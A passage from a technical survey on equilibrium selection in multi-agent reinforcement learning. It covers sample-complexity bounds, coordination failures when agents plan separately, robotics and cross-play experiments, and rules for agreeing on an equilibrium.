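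A smooth solver cannot prevent this in every general-sum game, because any rule that selects an exact equilibrium must sometimes jump to a distant one when the payoffs change slightly. Action values also do not always determine an equilibrium in these games, so a solver whose output depends smoothly on them may be unable to find one. Smoothed equilibrium concepts avoid the jumps by changing what counts as a solution.

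### The bounds in 2026

In the monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (November 2026) describe the current bounds for games that last a fixed number of steps H. Payoffs are sums of up to H rewards between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. They report that on the order of H³/ε² samples for each state, joint action and step are enough for a solver that returns a Nash equilibrium of the learned game. This matches the smooth-solver bound with H in place of 1/(1−γ).

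They also state the result for general-sum games, without restricting how the solver chooses among equilibria. The junction game fits into three steps, so the result cannot cover a solver that uses samples from the first step to choose equilibria at the second. The difficulty disappears if the solver works backwards from the last step and chooses each step's equilibrium using only data from that step and later ones, because the payoffs of the next states are then independent of the current step's samples.

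A discounted game whose states form loops has no last step to work backward from. Learning by playing the game, without a simulator, takes more samples. The algorithms in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) need on the order of H³|S||A|/ε² episodes for zero-sum games and H⁴|S|²|A|/ε² for general-sum games. The general-sum bound has an extra factor of |S|, the number of states.

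Recent work has concentrated on the number of joint actions, because any method that estimates the whole game needs more samples as that number grows. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) gives an algorithm that chooses its samples adaptively as it learns, which replaces the product of the players' numbers of actions with their sum. For ten players with two actions each, this reduces the factor from 1,024 to 20. The total number of samples is of order H⁴|S| times the sum, divided by ε². Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that replaces the sum with the largest number of actions available to any one player, which is 2 in this example, and conjecture that this bound is attainable.

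In general-sum games, however, the adaptive method finds a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint plan that no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore, and it may use a shared random signal to coordinate the players' actions. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) also aims for this kind of equilibrium, because Nash equilibria are generally intractable to compute.

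## What happens when each player samples and plans alone

The guarantees so far cover a strategy profile produced by a single run of one solver. Subramanian and colleagues do not address the case in which each player takes its strategy from the profile its own solver produces.

### The combined profile

Suppose there are N players, and let π⁽ⁱ⁾ be the full profile that player i's solver returns. Player i carries out only its own part, πᵢ⁽ⁱ⁾, so the strategies actually played are

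π° = (π₁⁽¹⁾, π₂⁽²⁾, …, π_N⁽ᴺ⁾).

The combined profile consists of the strategies the players use. If there are ten players, each computes a strategy for all ten, which makes a hundred strategies in total. Each player uses only its own, and the other ninety are predictions of what other players will do.

The robustness theorem limits player i's deviation gain only while the others follow π⁽ⁱ⁾, so it does not cover the combined profile.

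### Two players with their own data

In the two-route game with q = 0.8 for either match and 0 for a mismatch, each player calls the simulator n times for (L,L) and n times for (R,R). Each then chooses the equilibrium with the higher estimate, or tosses a coin if the estimates are equal. The two routes are equally good, so each player picks L with probability one half. The players' samples are independent, so for any n they pick different routes half the time.

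The players' expected payoff is 0.36, while a single planner with the same data would get them 0.72. When their plans don't match, either player could gain 0.72 by switching, even though each player's plan is an exact equilibrium of the true game.

More data helps if one route is better. Let q_L and q_R be the success probabilities for (L,L) and (R,R), and let g = q_L − q_R be positive. The difference between a player's two estimates has mean g and variance [q_L(1−q_L) + q_R(1−q_R)]/n. For large n it is approximately normal, so the probability e that a player picks the worse route is about

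e ≈ Φ( −g√n / √[q_L(1−q_L) + q_R(1−q_R)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A mismatch requires exactly one player to err, which happens with probability 2e(1−e). For q_L = 0.81 and q_R = 0.79 the results are:

| Calls per pair, n | One player picks R | Mismatch | Payoff, one planner | Payoff, separate planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 46% | 0.722 | 0.390 |
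| 1,000 | 13% | 23% | 0.727 | 0.562 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.729 | 0.729 |

With 1,000 calls, a single planner loses about 0.002 on average compared with always choosing L, and separate planners lose about 0.167, seventy times as much. The single planner errs as often as each separate planner does, but its error sends both players down the same route, which is almost as good as L. When only one of the separate planners errs, the players' choices don't match and they lose the entire payoff.

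Keeping the chance of a mismatch below 1% takes about 5,300 calls per pair. If the probabilities were 0.801 and 0.799, it would take about 530,000. For any n, the chance of a mismatch is nearly one half if the difference between the routes is small enough. So if players use this rule, no number of samples based only on the size of the game, the discount factor and the desired accuracy can keep the chance of a mismatch low in every game.

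### More players and more choices

Suppose N players each pick one of two routes and succeed only if they all pick the same one. If the routes are equally good, all N agree with probability 2^(1−N). This probability is 1/2 for two players, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten, so ten players have an expected payoff of about 0.0014. If the routes have probabilities 0.81 and 0.79 and each player makes 1,000 calls per route, all ten agree only about 24% of the time.

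The deviation gain can be zero despite this failure. If ten players split five against five, a player who switches makes it six against four, and everyone still gets 0. Since nobody can gain by switching alone, the combined profile is an exact MPE of the true game. A player can gain only if exactly one of the ten chooses differently from the other nine, which happens about 2% of the time. In almost 98% of cases, the players end up in an equilibrium that gives everyone 0 and that none of them planned.

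*Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates separate planning with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but the whole pattern can be rotated by any angle, so there are infinitely many equilibria. With three players, each is then a third of the ring from its nearest neighbour. If each player computes an equilibrium alone, with its own random rotation, the three points are independent and the average distance to the nearest neighbour is only a sixth of the ring. Brown and Sandholm doubted that playing an equilibrium was the right goal with more than two players, so they designed Pluribus, their six-player poker program, to beat human professionals in practice.

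Two players also have more chances to disagree when they have more choices to make. Suppose the game sends them at random to one of ten junctions, each with its own data and two equally good routes. Their expected payoff from the start is half the maximum, as with one junction. But an MPE must be an equilibrium at every junction, and the players agree at all ten with probability 1/1,024. With probabilities of 0.81 and 0.79 and 10,000 calls per pair, a game with 1,000 junctions has a 33% chance of at least one mismatch. Doubling the calls brings this below 0.1%, so the number of junctions is a minor problem when there are no near-ties.

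Returning to the same junction is different, because a player following a Markov strategy makes the same choice there every time. As long as the players keep to their plans, they will either match on every visit or mismatch on every visit.

### Different data and different solvers

In these examples both players choose by the same rule and disagree only because their learned games differ, but players can also disagree when both know the game exactly. Suppose each player's solver starts both players at the same random probability of choosing L, between 0 and 1, and then repeatedly shifts probability towards the better route, as in the map that Deng and colleagues use. With q_L = 0.81 and q_R = 0.79, L is the better route if the other player picks it with probability above 0.494. About 50.6% of starting points therefore lead to (L,L) and the rest to (R,R). If the two solvers start from independent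 random points, the players choose different routes almost half the time.

*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes this failure in a pursuit game. If each player solves the game separately, the pursuer may find an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader finds one in which it turns left.

In many games, more data removes the disagreement caused by players having different samples. As the samples accumulate, all the learned games approach the true game. If the players share a selection rule that is continuous at the true game, their chosen profiles approach the same equilibrium, and so does the combined profile. If the rule is discontinuous there, as it is when the two routes are equally good, the disagreement persists. More data never removes the disagreement caused by different solvers. Even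 if the players pooled all their samples and learned the same game, their solvers could still return different equilibria of it.

### When separate planning is safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, if the players take their strategies from two different α-approximate MPEs, the two strategies together form a 4α-approximate MPE. This holds regardless of which samples and solvers produced the equilibria, because each strategy guarantees its player a payoff at most 2α below the game's value to that player.

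The factor of four cannot be improved. In the following game, played once, player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and the entries are player 1's payoffs:

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 |

Both (A,D) and (B,E) are 0.01-approximate equilibria. If player 1 follows the first and player 2 the second, they play (A,E), where player 1 gets −0.02 but could get 0.02 by choosing C instead.

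The guarantee holds only for two players. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues give a three-player zero-sum game in which players a, b and c each pick heads or tails. Player a wins 1 from b if their choices match and loses 1 to b if they differ. Player b plays the same game against c, and c plays it against a.

All heads and all tails are both equilibria. If a plays tails while b and c play heads, c gets −2 and could get 2 by switching to tails. Cai and colleagues also prove that linear programming finds an equilibrium of any game in this class efficiently, but players who solve the game separately can still choose different equilibria and do badly.

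Some games that are not zero-sum also have interchangeable equilibria, meaning that if each player plays its part of some equilibrium, even a different one from the others, the result is an equilibrium. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves this for games in which a defender protects some targets and an attacker, who cannot observe the defender's strategy, chooses one to attack. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the defender's can depend on which equilibrium strategy the attacker uses, so the defender may get less than it planned for. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) proves interchangeability for a related class, where the catcher can follow one equilibrium and the evaders another. These results concern exact equilibria of one known game, so they solve the problem of players' solvers choosing different equilibria, but do not by themselves cover players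 who learn different models of the game.

Dominant strategies are safe for a simpler reason, since a player who has one does not need to predict the others. Suppose that in every state one of a player's actions is better than the rest by more than m, whatever the others do. If every payoff in the learned game is within m/2 of its true value, the same action is best there too. When this holds for all players, every solver returns the same profile, which is an exact equilibrium of the true game. That equilibrium may still be a poor one, as in the one-state prisoners' dilemma, where separate planners will reliably both defect.

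With too little data, players can fail to coordinate even when one action is dominant. Suppose q is 0.8 for (L,L), 0.3 for a mismatch and 0.28 for (R,R). L is dominant, but with 100 calls per pair, (R,R) is a false equilibrium of the learned game about a quarter of the time. A player whose solver returns that equilibrium picks R. If the other player picks L, both get 0.27, and the player who picked R could gain 0.45 by switching.

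### One equilibrium, and how far it moves

If a game has a single MPE and that equilibrium is regular, planning alone is also safe given enough data, because every solver must then return nearly the same profile. Doraszelski and Escobar showed that a regular equilibrium changes smoothly with the transition probabilities. A small transition error δ therefore changes each player's action probabilities in any state by at most Kδ in total variation, where the constant K is the equilibrium's sensitivity.

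A bound for the combined profile follows from this in two steps. If k players each change their action probabilities by at most d in every state, no payoff changes by more than kd · span(r)/(1−γ). Moving from the true equilibrium to the combined profile changes all N strategies in a player's current payoff, and the N−1 strategies of the others in the best payoff available. With d = Kδ, the deviation gain is therefore at most

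(2N−1) · Kδ · span(r)/(1−γ).

With two players the gain is often much smaller than this. Suppose that in every state each player uses the same set of actions in both plans, though perhaps with different probabilities. In player 2's learned game, every action that player 1 uses is a best response to player 2's strategy, so player 1's own mixture of those actions is too. If no payoff in that learned game is wrong by more than η, player 1 can gain at most 2η in the true game. The same bound holds for player 2, and it does not depend on K. The argument fails with three players, because the other two may be following different plans.

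Sensitivity still affects how much the players earn. Suppose the joint choice separately determines the chance that player 1 will be paid 1 in every later period and the chance that player 2 will be:

| Choices (player 1, player 2) | Player 1 paid | Player 2 paid |
|---|---|---|
| (L,L) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| (L,R) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| (R,L) | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| (R,R) | 0.11 | 0.40 |

In the only equilibrium, which is regular, both players randomise evenly. Player 1's model is exact and predicts a payoff of 0.45. Player 2's model has one entry of 0.904 instead of 0.90 and is otherwise exact. Player 2 then picks L with probability 0.417 instead of 0.5, a shift about twenty times as large as the error. Player 1 gets 0.391 instead of 0.45, but could gain less than 0.001 by deviating.

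### Network games in which each player conjectures its own game

Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, study losses of this kind in network games. The players act once, and each chooses a number, or a list of numbers, such as a quantity to produce or an amount of power to store. In the one-number case, player i's cost is

Jᵢ(x) = ½xᵢ² − xᵢ · (bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ),

where xᵢ is the player's action, bᵢ is an outside shock, such as demand, and Wᵢⱼ measures how strongly player j's action affects player i. The best response is bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. If the interactions are not too strong, there is exactly one equilibrium, x = (I − W)⁻¹b, so any disagreement comes from different models and not from a choice among equilibria.

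Each player knows its own cost but has to conjecture the rest of the game. It solves its conjectured game and carries out its own part of the solution. The game-to-real gap is the cost the player incurs minus the cost it predicted. The deviation gain compares the player's cost with the lowest cost it could have achieved against the same opponents. In the two-route game with two players, a mismatch makes both measures 0.72 for each player. When ten players split five against five, each player's cost is 0.72 above its prediction, but the deviation gain is zero.

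If the players agree on W and disagree only about the shocks, the exact gap is

xᵢ⁽ⁱ⁾ · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ − xⱼ⁽ʲ⁾).

Here xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is what player i expects j to do, and xⱼ⁽ʲ⁾ is what j does. Ferguson and colleagues write this in terms of the players' forecasts, and derive an upper bound:

D · ‖b⁽ⁱ⁾‖ · Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| / σ².

D is the largest distance between any two forecasts, b⁽ⁱ⁾ is player i's forecast, and σ is the smallest singular value of I − W, which is the smallest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. When σ is small, a slight change in the shocks can move the equilibrium far. σ appears twice in the bound because it limits both player i's own action and the error in its predictions of the others.

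No bound on the gap can depend on D alone, because for any D above zero and any number M, some network gives every player a gap larger than M. One example is a ring of three players, each affected by one neighbour with weight w. Each player forecasts a shock slightly below 1 for itself and exactly 1 for the other two. As w approaches 1, the gap grows without limit.

The predicted costs in this ring grow even faster than the gap, so the gap becomes a shrinking share of them. The table compares the ring with two examples, not from the paper, in which two players affect each other with the same weight. In all three, w = 0.999 and D is about 0.014. The two-player figures are for player 1.

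| Forecasts | Predicted cost | Gap | Deviation gain | Upper bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring: 0.99 for oneself, 1 for the others | −497,000 | 6.6 | 0.00002 | 24,400 |
| Two players: (1, 1) and (0.99, 0.99) | −500,000 | 9,990 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Two players: (1, −1) and (0.99, −1.01) | −0.125 | 5.0 | 50 | 20,000 |

In the ring, the combined actions are almost an exact equilibrium, with a gap of about 0.001% of the predicted cost. The last example better supports Ferguson and colleagues' claim. Player 1 expects a small benefit but suffers a loss forty times as large because of a disagreement of 0.01 about each shock. The upper bound is within a factor of about two in the second example but far too high in the other two.

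Disagreement about the network can have the same effect, even if everyone agrees on the shocks. Ferguson and colleagues state this result for every player, but in the example they use to prove it, only the second of three players has a gap. Setting all three shocks to 1 gives every player a gap. If each player thinks its own incoming link has weight 0.99 and the other two have weight 1, every player's gap is about 590.

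When the players agree on the pattern of links but not on their overall strength, Ferguson and colleagues obtain a bound with three small singular values in the denominator instead of two. The printed bound omits the squared size of the shocks, which it should include because doubling every shock quadruples the gap.

The formula for the gap also shows which forecasts matter most to a player. In a ten-player network, Ferguson and colleagues compare two mistakes by player 4, who forecasts a shock of 2 for one other player when everyone else forecasts 1. Player 4 loses more when the mistake is about player 3 (3.78) than when it is about player 5 (3.11), although player 5 is the most central player by the usual measure. A player who looks only at centrality when deciding where to buy better information could therefore choose wrongly. In their simulations on a random network, larger disagreements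 produced a wider spread of results, and some players did better than they had predicted.

One might hope that players who observe the state and replan at every step would correct such errors. Yıldırım, Collins and Ferguson (2026), in *Stability Despite Misalignment*, show that replanning can fail. In their example a single number x describes the state, and it changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ + u₁ₜ + u₂ₜ,

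where u₁ₜ and u₂ₜ are the two agents' actions, each between −50 and 50. If neither agent acts, x shrinks towards zero by itself. At each step, both agents observe x, solve a three-step game and carry out the first action of their own part. Each agent knows how the system moves and what its own costs are, but is wrong about the other's costs.

If both agents used the same game, whether the first agent's or the second's, x would settle at zero. When each uses its own, zero becomes unstable, and x moves away until it settles near 309 or −309, depending on which side of zero it started. At every step, both agents forecast that x is about to shrink. Yıldırım and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees stability when the agents' games differ, for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Players who plan alone can't check this condition, because doing so requires knowing every agent's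 conjectured game.

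## Experiments on players who follow different equilibria

When two vehicles meet in a narrow space, either can go first, so the game usually has at least two equilibria. Robotics researchers have studied what happens when the vehicles' planners choose different equilibria. Researchers who train game-playing agents have measured a similar failure to coordinate by pairing agents from separate training runs.

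### Robots with different plans

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that lets its user choose among equilibria. The planner searches over the robots' joint movements and discards any plan in which one robot could lower its own cost by moving differently. It returns the remaining plan with the lowest overall cost, such as a weighted sum of the robots' own costs. In an example with two robots at an intersection, robot 1 crosses first if the weight on its cost is 0.5 or more, and robot 2 crosses first if the weight is lower. If the robots planned separately, one with a weight of 0.49 and the other with 0.51, they could therefore both wait or both go.

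Engle and colleagues then gave the robots plans from different equilibria of the same game. When each robot carried out its plan without adjusting it, most of the test cases ended in a collision.

In a second version, each robot replanned at every step from everyone's current positions and chose the equilibrium with the lowest cost to itself. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision, including a motorway merge and overtaking with oncoming traffic. The exceptions were simple encounters, such as two cars that started far apart on a racetrack, where the robots' lowest-cost equilibria were nearly the same. Engle and colleagues give no counts for either version. They suggest that mismatched equilibria may also explain some accidents between human drivers, but they did not test people, and such accidents can have other causes, such as a driver misjudging another car's speed.

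Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, do give counts. They simulated two vehicles that meet in a corridor too narrow for both, with a side lane where one can wait. In equilibrium A one vehicle pulls aside, and in equilibrium B the other does. They also tested a priority rule, which gives way to whichever vehicle is closer to the narrow stretch, and an adaptive strategy. The table shows how many of 100 runs succeeded for each pairing:

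| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2: A | Vehicle 2: B | Vehicle 2: priority rule | Vehicle 2: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Priority rule | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vehicles committed to different equilibria failed every time. The priority rule failed in 24 of 100 runs even when both vehicles used it. Qi and colleagues attribute these failures to encounters in which the vehicles are almost equally close, so that noise and delay lead them to opposite conclusions about who has priority. Every selection rule must switch between equilibria at some point, and in these runs the two vehicles ended up on opposite sides of that point despite using the same rule.

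### When replanning helps

In the earlier *ALGAMES* study, Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021) found that replanning removed most mismatches. They simulated two cars merging from a ramp, each running its own copy of the same solver. They gave the copies very different starting guesses and repeated the test from 100 random initial positions. At first, the cars' predictions differed substantially in about a third of the runs, but mismatches quickly fell to two in 100 as the cars replanned. In one run, each car initially planned to let the other go ahead, but after 0.2 seconds both plans had the car on the ramp going first.

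The solver usually returns the equilibrium closest to its starting guess, which keeps a car from switching back and forth between plans. Le Cleac'h and colleagues explain that a mismatch can still end when one of the equilibria becomes impossible, for instance because a car would have to brake too hard or leave the road. When the mismatch persisted, each car typically kept to much the same plan.

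The two studies probably differ largely because their players disagreed for different reasons. In ALGAMES, the cars disagreed because of their initial guesses, and nothing renewed the disagreement later. In the nested-search study, each robot chose its favourite equilibrium again at every step, so the robots kept disagreeing as long as their favourites differed.

The exit game, in which a firm that leaves gets 0.5 and the one that stays gets 0.9, shows how much this can matter. Suppose each firm replans every period and chooses the equilibrium in which the other leaves. Both stay, the state doesn't change, and they make the same choice again next period, so each earns 0 forever. The alternatives below use only the two equilibria in which one firm leaves immediately:

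| How the firms choose an equilibrium | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|
| Each chooses its own favourite every period | 0 |
| Each chooses at random once and keeps to it | 0.475 |
| Each chooses at random again every period | 0.613 |
| One random choice for both firms | 0.7 |

Replanning with a new random choice helps when both firms have stayed, because they may choose differently next time, but it can't help if both have already left.

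The two driving studies also differ in other ways. The nested-search robots moved in one-second steps, so they apparently replanned about once a second, while the ALGAMES planner averaged 69 updates a second in a three-car merge. Engle and colleagues counted collisions, while Le Cleac'h and colleagues counted differences between the cars' predictions, which may disappear before they cause harm. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the explanation based on the cause of the disagreement is still an inference.

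Using the same solver may also have helped the ALGAMES cars. When cars must keep a minimum distance from each other, the game can have a continuum of equilibria that differ in how much each car does to avoid a collision. ALGAMES rules out most of these equilibria by always giving the cars equal Lagrange multipliers for a shared constraint. Two cars with different solvers might not both follow this rule.

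### Inferring the other players' equilibrium

A robot can also watch the other players and work out which equilibrium they are following. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, tested this with a robot and two simulated people crossing an open area. They found eight kinds of equilibrium. All three players can circle clockwise or anticlockwise, or they can pass through the middle in any of six orders. The robot knows everyone's goals and costs and assumes that the people already agree on an equilibrium. It then proceeds as follows:

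1. It draws 50 random starting guesses and solves the game from each, which gives a set of candidate equilibria with equal weights.
2. Every tenth of a second, it updates each candidate and predicts where the players should now be.
3. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability density of the observed positions, using a normal distribution around the prediction.
4. It merges candidates that have become the same equilibrium and carries out its own part of the one with the highest weight.

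Small differences in probability add up quickly. If each observation is 1.5 times as probable under one equilibrium as under another, ten observations change the odds by a factor of about 58, which takes one second at ten observations a second.

Peters and colleagues compared this robot with one that also replanned at every step but kept to an equilibrium it chose at random at the start. Over 100 simulations, inference lowered costs for both the people and the robot. With five players, the robot's own improvement was even larger, because a random choice was less likely to fit what the others were doing.

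Replanning alone therefore left the players substantially worse off, unlike in most of the ALGAMES runs. One possible reason is that the open area had no walls or road edges to make one of the equilibria impossible.

The method has several limits. The robot cannot infer an equilibrium that none of its starting guesses leads to. With five players, an average planning step took 3.2 seconds, although the robot had to act every tenth of a second. The simulated people also followed equilibria from the same solver and had already agreed on one, which real people may not do.

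If every player adapts to the others, they can keep failing to coordinate. Suppose two players repeatedly choose L or R, and each copies the other's last choice. If one starts with L and the other with R, they will swap choices every round and never match.

The adaptive strategy that Qi and colleagues tested avoids this problem. Each vehicle keeps a number z, which is positive if it is inclined to go first and negative if it is inclined to give way. It estimates the other vehicle's number from its movements. In the simplest version, vehicle 1's number changes according to

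dz₁/dt = −c·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂)),

where c, ρ and κ are positive constants, and vehicle 2 uses the same equation with the indices exchanged. If the two numbers are equal, the last term is zero and both numbers shrink towards zero. If they are opposite, with z₁ = z and z₂ = −z, then for small z the equation is approximately

dz/dt = (2κρ − c)·z.

When ρ is greater than c/(2κ), even a slight difference grows until one vehicle goes first and the other gives way. If the other vehicle is already committed to an equilibrium, the adaptive one settles on the matching role. The adaptive vehicle succeeded in every run against all four types of strategy, including its own.

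This guarantee assumes that both vehicles know the same set of equilibria and have time to settle before they must act. Qi and colleagues also assume that their method for finding the equilibria converges and that every state outside the failure set has an equilibrium without randomisation. The experiment doesn't cover vehicles that have learned different games, whose sets of equilibria might differ. Both this method and the one used by Peters and colleagues rely on memory of the other players' past moves, which a Markov strategy for the original game does not use.

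*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* uses inference in a pursuit game where the players cannot always see each other. It distinguishes a "shared brain", which computes one equilibrium for all players, from "separate brains", where each player computes its own. With separate brains, the players' beliefs about each other's positions can also diverge, because each player updates its beliefs using its own equilibrium.

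When players may follow different equilibria, a player can solve the game several times and use each solution to update part of its beliefs. It then gives less weight to the parts that fit later observations badly. In games of 100 steps, players that computed more equilibria did better and predicted their opponents' positions more accurately. These tests varied the number of solutions per player but did not directly compare shared and separate brains.

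The harm from a mismatch is surprising because, apart from penalties for leaving the playing area, this is a two-player zero-sum game, in which players can normally combine parts of different equilibria safely. But the solver improves strategies in small steps and may find only a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a large one might. A strategy from a local equilibrium may not guarantee the value of the game, so combining it with parts of another equilibrium is not necessarily safe.

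### Cross-play between separately trained agents

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which the same training run controls all the players. Cross-play pairs agents from different runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two runs, a and b, as

½ · [ J(πᵃ₁, πᵇ₂) + J(πᵇ₁, πᵃ₂) ],

where J is the players' shared payoff and πᵃ₁ is the strategy that run a produced for player 1. Each term is the payoff of a combined profile. The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. In the two-route game with equally good routes, it is the 0.36 that players lose by planning separately.

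Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to close this gap by using the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Other-Play trains an agent with a partner whose strategy has been relabelled at random, so it maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random symmetry. The agent can then no longer rely on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options.

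Their first test uses ten levers. Two players each pick a lever and receive a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 in training, but separately trained agents usually pick different ones. If an agent picks the tenth lever with probability x, and otherwise one of the other nine, its Other-Play score is

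0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9.

Under the Other-Play objective, the expected payoff is 0.9 if agents always pick the tenth lever and only about 0.11 if they never do. In the experiment, Other-Play agents learned to pick the tenth lever and earned 0.9 both in training and with new partners.

Other-Play needs an option that is not interchangeable with the others. In the two-route game with equally good routes, exchanging L and R is a symmetry, so every strategy has an Other-Play score of 0.36. If the players had a third route with a success probability of 0.7, Other-Play would choose it, for a payoff of 0.63.

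Other-Play also requires the game's symmetries as input. If one player's samples give success probabilities of 0.83 for L and 0.77 for R, the routes are no longer symmetric in that player's learned game. Other-Play applied to that game would choose L, while a partner with different samples might choose R. Players who plan from data would therefore need to know in advance which differences between their estimates to ignore.

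The gap can remain large even when the symmetries are known. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that three copies of an Other-Play agent scored 23.98 out of 25 in this game, while agents from three different training runs scored only 17.36 together. The paper also introduces a training method that starts without conventions, and agents trained this way had a much smaller gap.

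Wolski and colleagues tested whether differences in programming make agents coordinate worse. They trained 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative card game, varying details such as the type of neural network and the learning schedule. They trained each version eight times and kept the 11 versions that scored at least 5 on average in self-play. Agents from different runs of the same version scored 4.89 together, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

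This suggests that players who agree on a training method don't need to use identical code. But one team wrote all the versions, for one game and one underlying learning algorithm, and the test excluded versions that performed poorly. Independent teams could vary more in how they interpret the same instructions.

### Language-model agents

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models tools for writing and running programs. The agents wrote their strategies as code and improved them through self-play alone. They achieved the best results so far on Yokai and on Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, which shows that self-play can produce strategies that also work with unfamiliar partners.

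*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports less success. In one of its games, Cat & Dog, agents can either give up some reward to reveal information safely or rely on a convention that their partner may not share. Agents tended to justify whichever convention they chose as the only "natural" one. A Gemini agent used this idea to coordinate successfully, but coordination got worse when the researchers tested it as a general strategy with other models, even though both players used the same model. Agents that wrote code often based their conventions on alphabetical order but failed to agree on the order itself.

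The two sets of results are compatible because an agent can outperform earlier methods and still have a gap between self-play and cross-play. The same model can also produce different reasoning from one run to the next, so players that share a model may still follow different equilibria.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested thirteen language models in games played once without communication. They told each model that the other players were copies of it and compared its performance with the Nash equilibrium. Some models beat this baseline in two-player games, but performance fell substantially in team games with four or more interchangeable players, especially when the players had many actions. This fits the theoretical result that the chance of agreeing by luck falls rapidly as the number of players grows.

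### Different seeds and different data

None of these experiments directly tests players who draw separate samples of a stochastic game and then each solve the game they have learned. In the driving studies, the players usually know the same game and differ in their starting guess or in how they choose an equilibrium. Many of the games also involve hidden information, so Markov strategies based on a fully observed state do not cover them.

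Cross-play comes somewhat closer because separately trained agents learn from different experience. A new random seed changes both the agent's initial neural network and the games it plays during training, and the experiments do not separate these two effects. The priority-rule test by Qi and colleagues is also similar in one respect, because both vehicles apply the same rule to slightly different observations, but the uncertainty is about the current situation rather than the transition probabilities.

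Mismatch rates from different starting guesses may not predict mismatch rates from different data well. In the two-route game with success probabilities of 0.81 and 0.79, solvers that shift probability towards the better route disagree almost half the time if they start from independent random guesses, even when both players know the game exactly. If the players instead share a starting guess of 0.7 for L and each draw 100 samples per matching pair, both will almost certainly choose L. With a shared starting guess of 0.5, each chooses the route with the higher estimated success probability, and they disagree nearly as often as with random guesses.

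A direct test would keep the solver and starting guess fixed and change only the samples. Subramanian and colleagues already did most of this experiment when they sampled their three-state game 1,000 times and solved each learned game. Pairing player 1's strategy from one run with player 2's from another would measure the effect of separate data. The existing runs allow 999,000 such pairings, so no further sampling is needed.

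## Reaching the same equilibrium by rules, shared randomness or messages

Players who cannot watch each other during play, or who have no time to adjust, must make sure before play starts that they will choose the same equilibrium. They can agree on a rule for choosing one, share a random number, or exchange messages once they have their data. Players who have time to learn together can also let the learning process determine which equilibrium they play.

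### Rules based on payoffs

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. If one route in the two-route game is clearly better, players who agree to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium will take it. The rule doesn't select an equilibrium when the routes are equally good, or in the exit game, where the firms prefer different equilibria.

Risk dominance accounts for what a player loses if the other player does something else. Suppose each player now has its own chance of being paid. L succeeds with probability 0.8 if both players pick it and never succeeds if only one does. R succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever the other player does. Both (L,L) and (R,R) are equilibria, worth 0.72 and 0.54 to each player, so (L,L) is payoff-dominant. But a player who thinks the other is equally likely to pick L or R expects 0.36 from L and 0.54 from R.

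Economists call this kind of game a stag hunt. In games with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. Each player would lose 0.18 by deviating from (L,L) and 0.54 by deviating from (R,R), so (R,R) is risk-dominant. If one player follows payoff dominance and plays L while the other follows risk dominance and plays R, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.54.

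The two rules cannot conflict in a game where two players have two actions each and always receive the same payoff as each other. If (L,L) is worth more than (R,R), both losses in its product are larger. If the two are worth the same, their products are equal, so risk dominance can't break a tie in the original two-route game.

### Fixed orderings and margins

Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* considers agents that share one payoff function and coordinate through conventions, or "social laws". One such convention puts the players and their actions in a fixed order, and the players choose the optimal joint action that comes first in that order. If L comes before R and the routes are equally good, everyone picks L.

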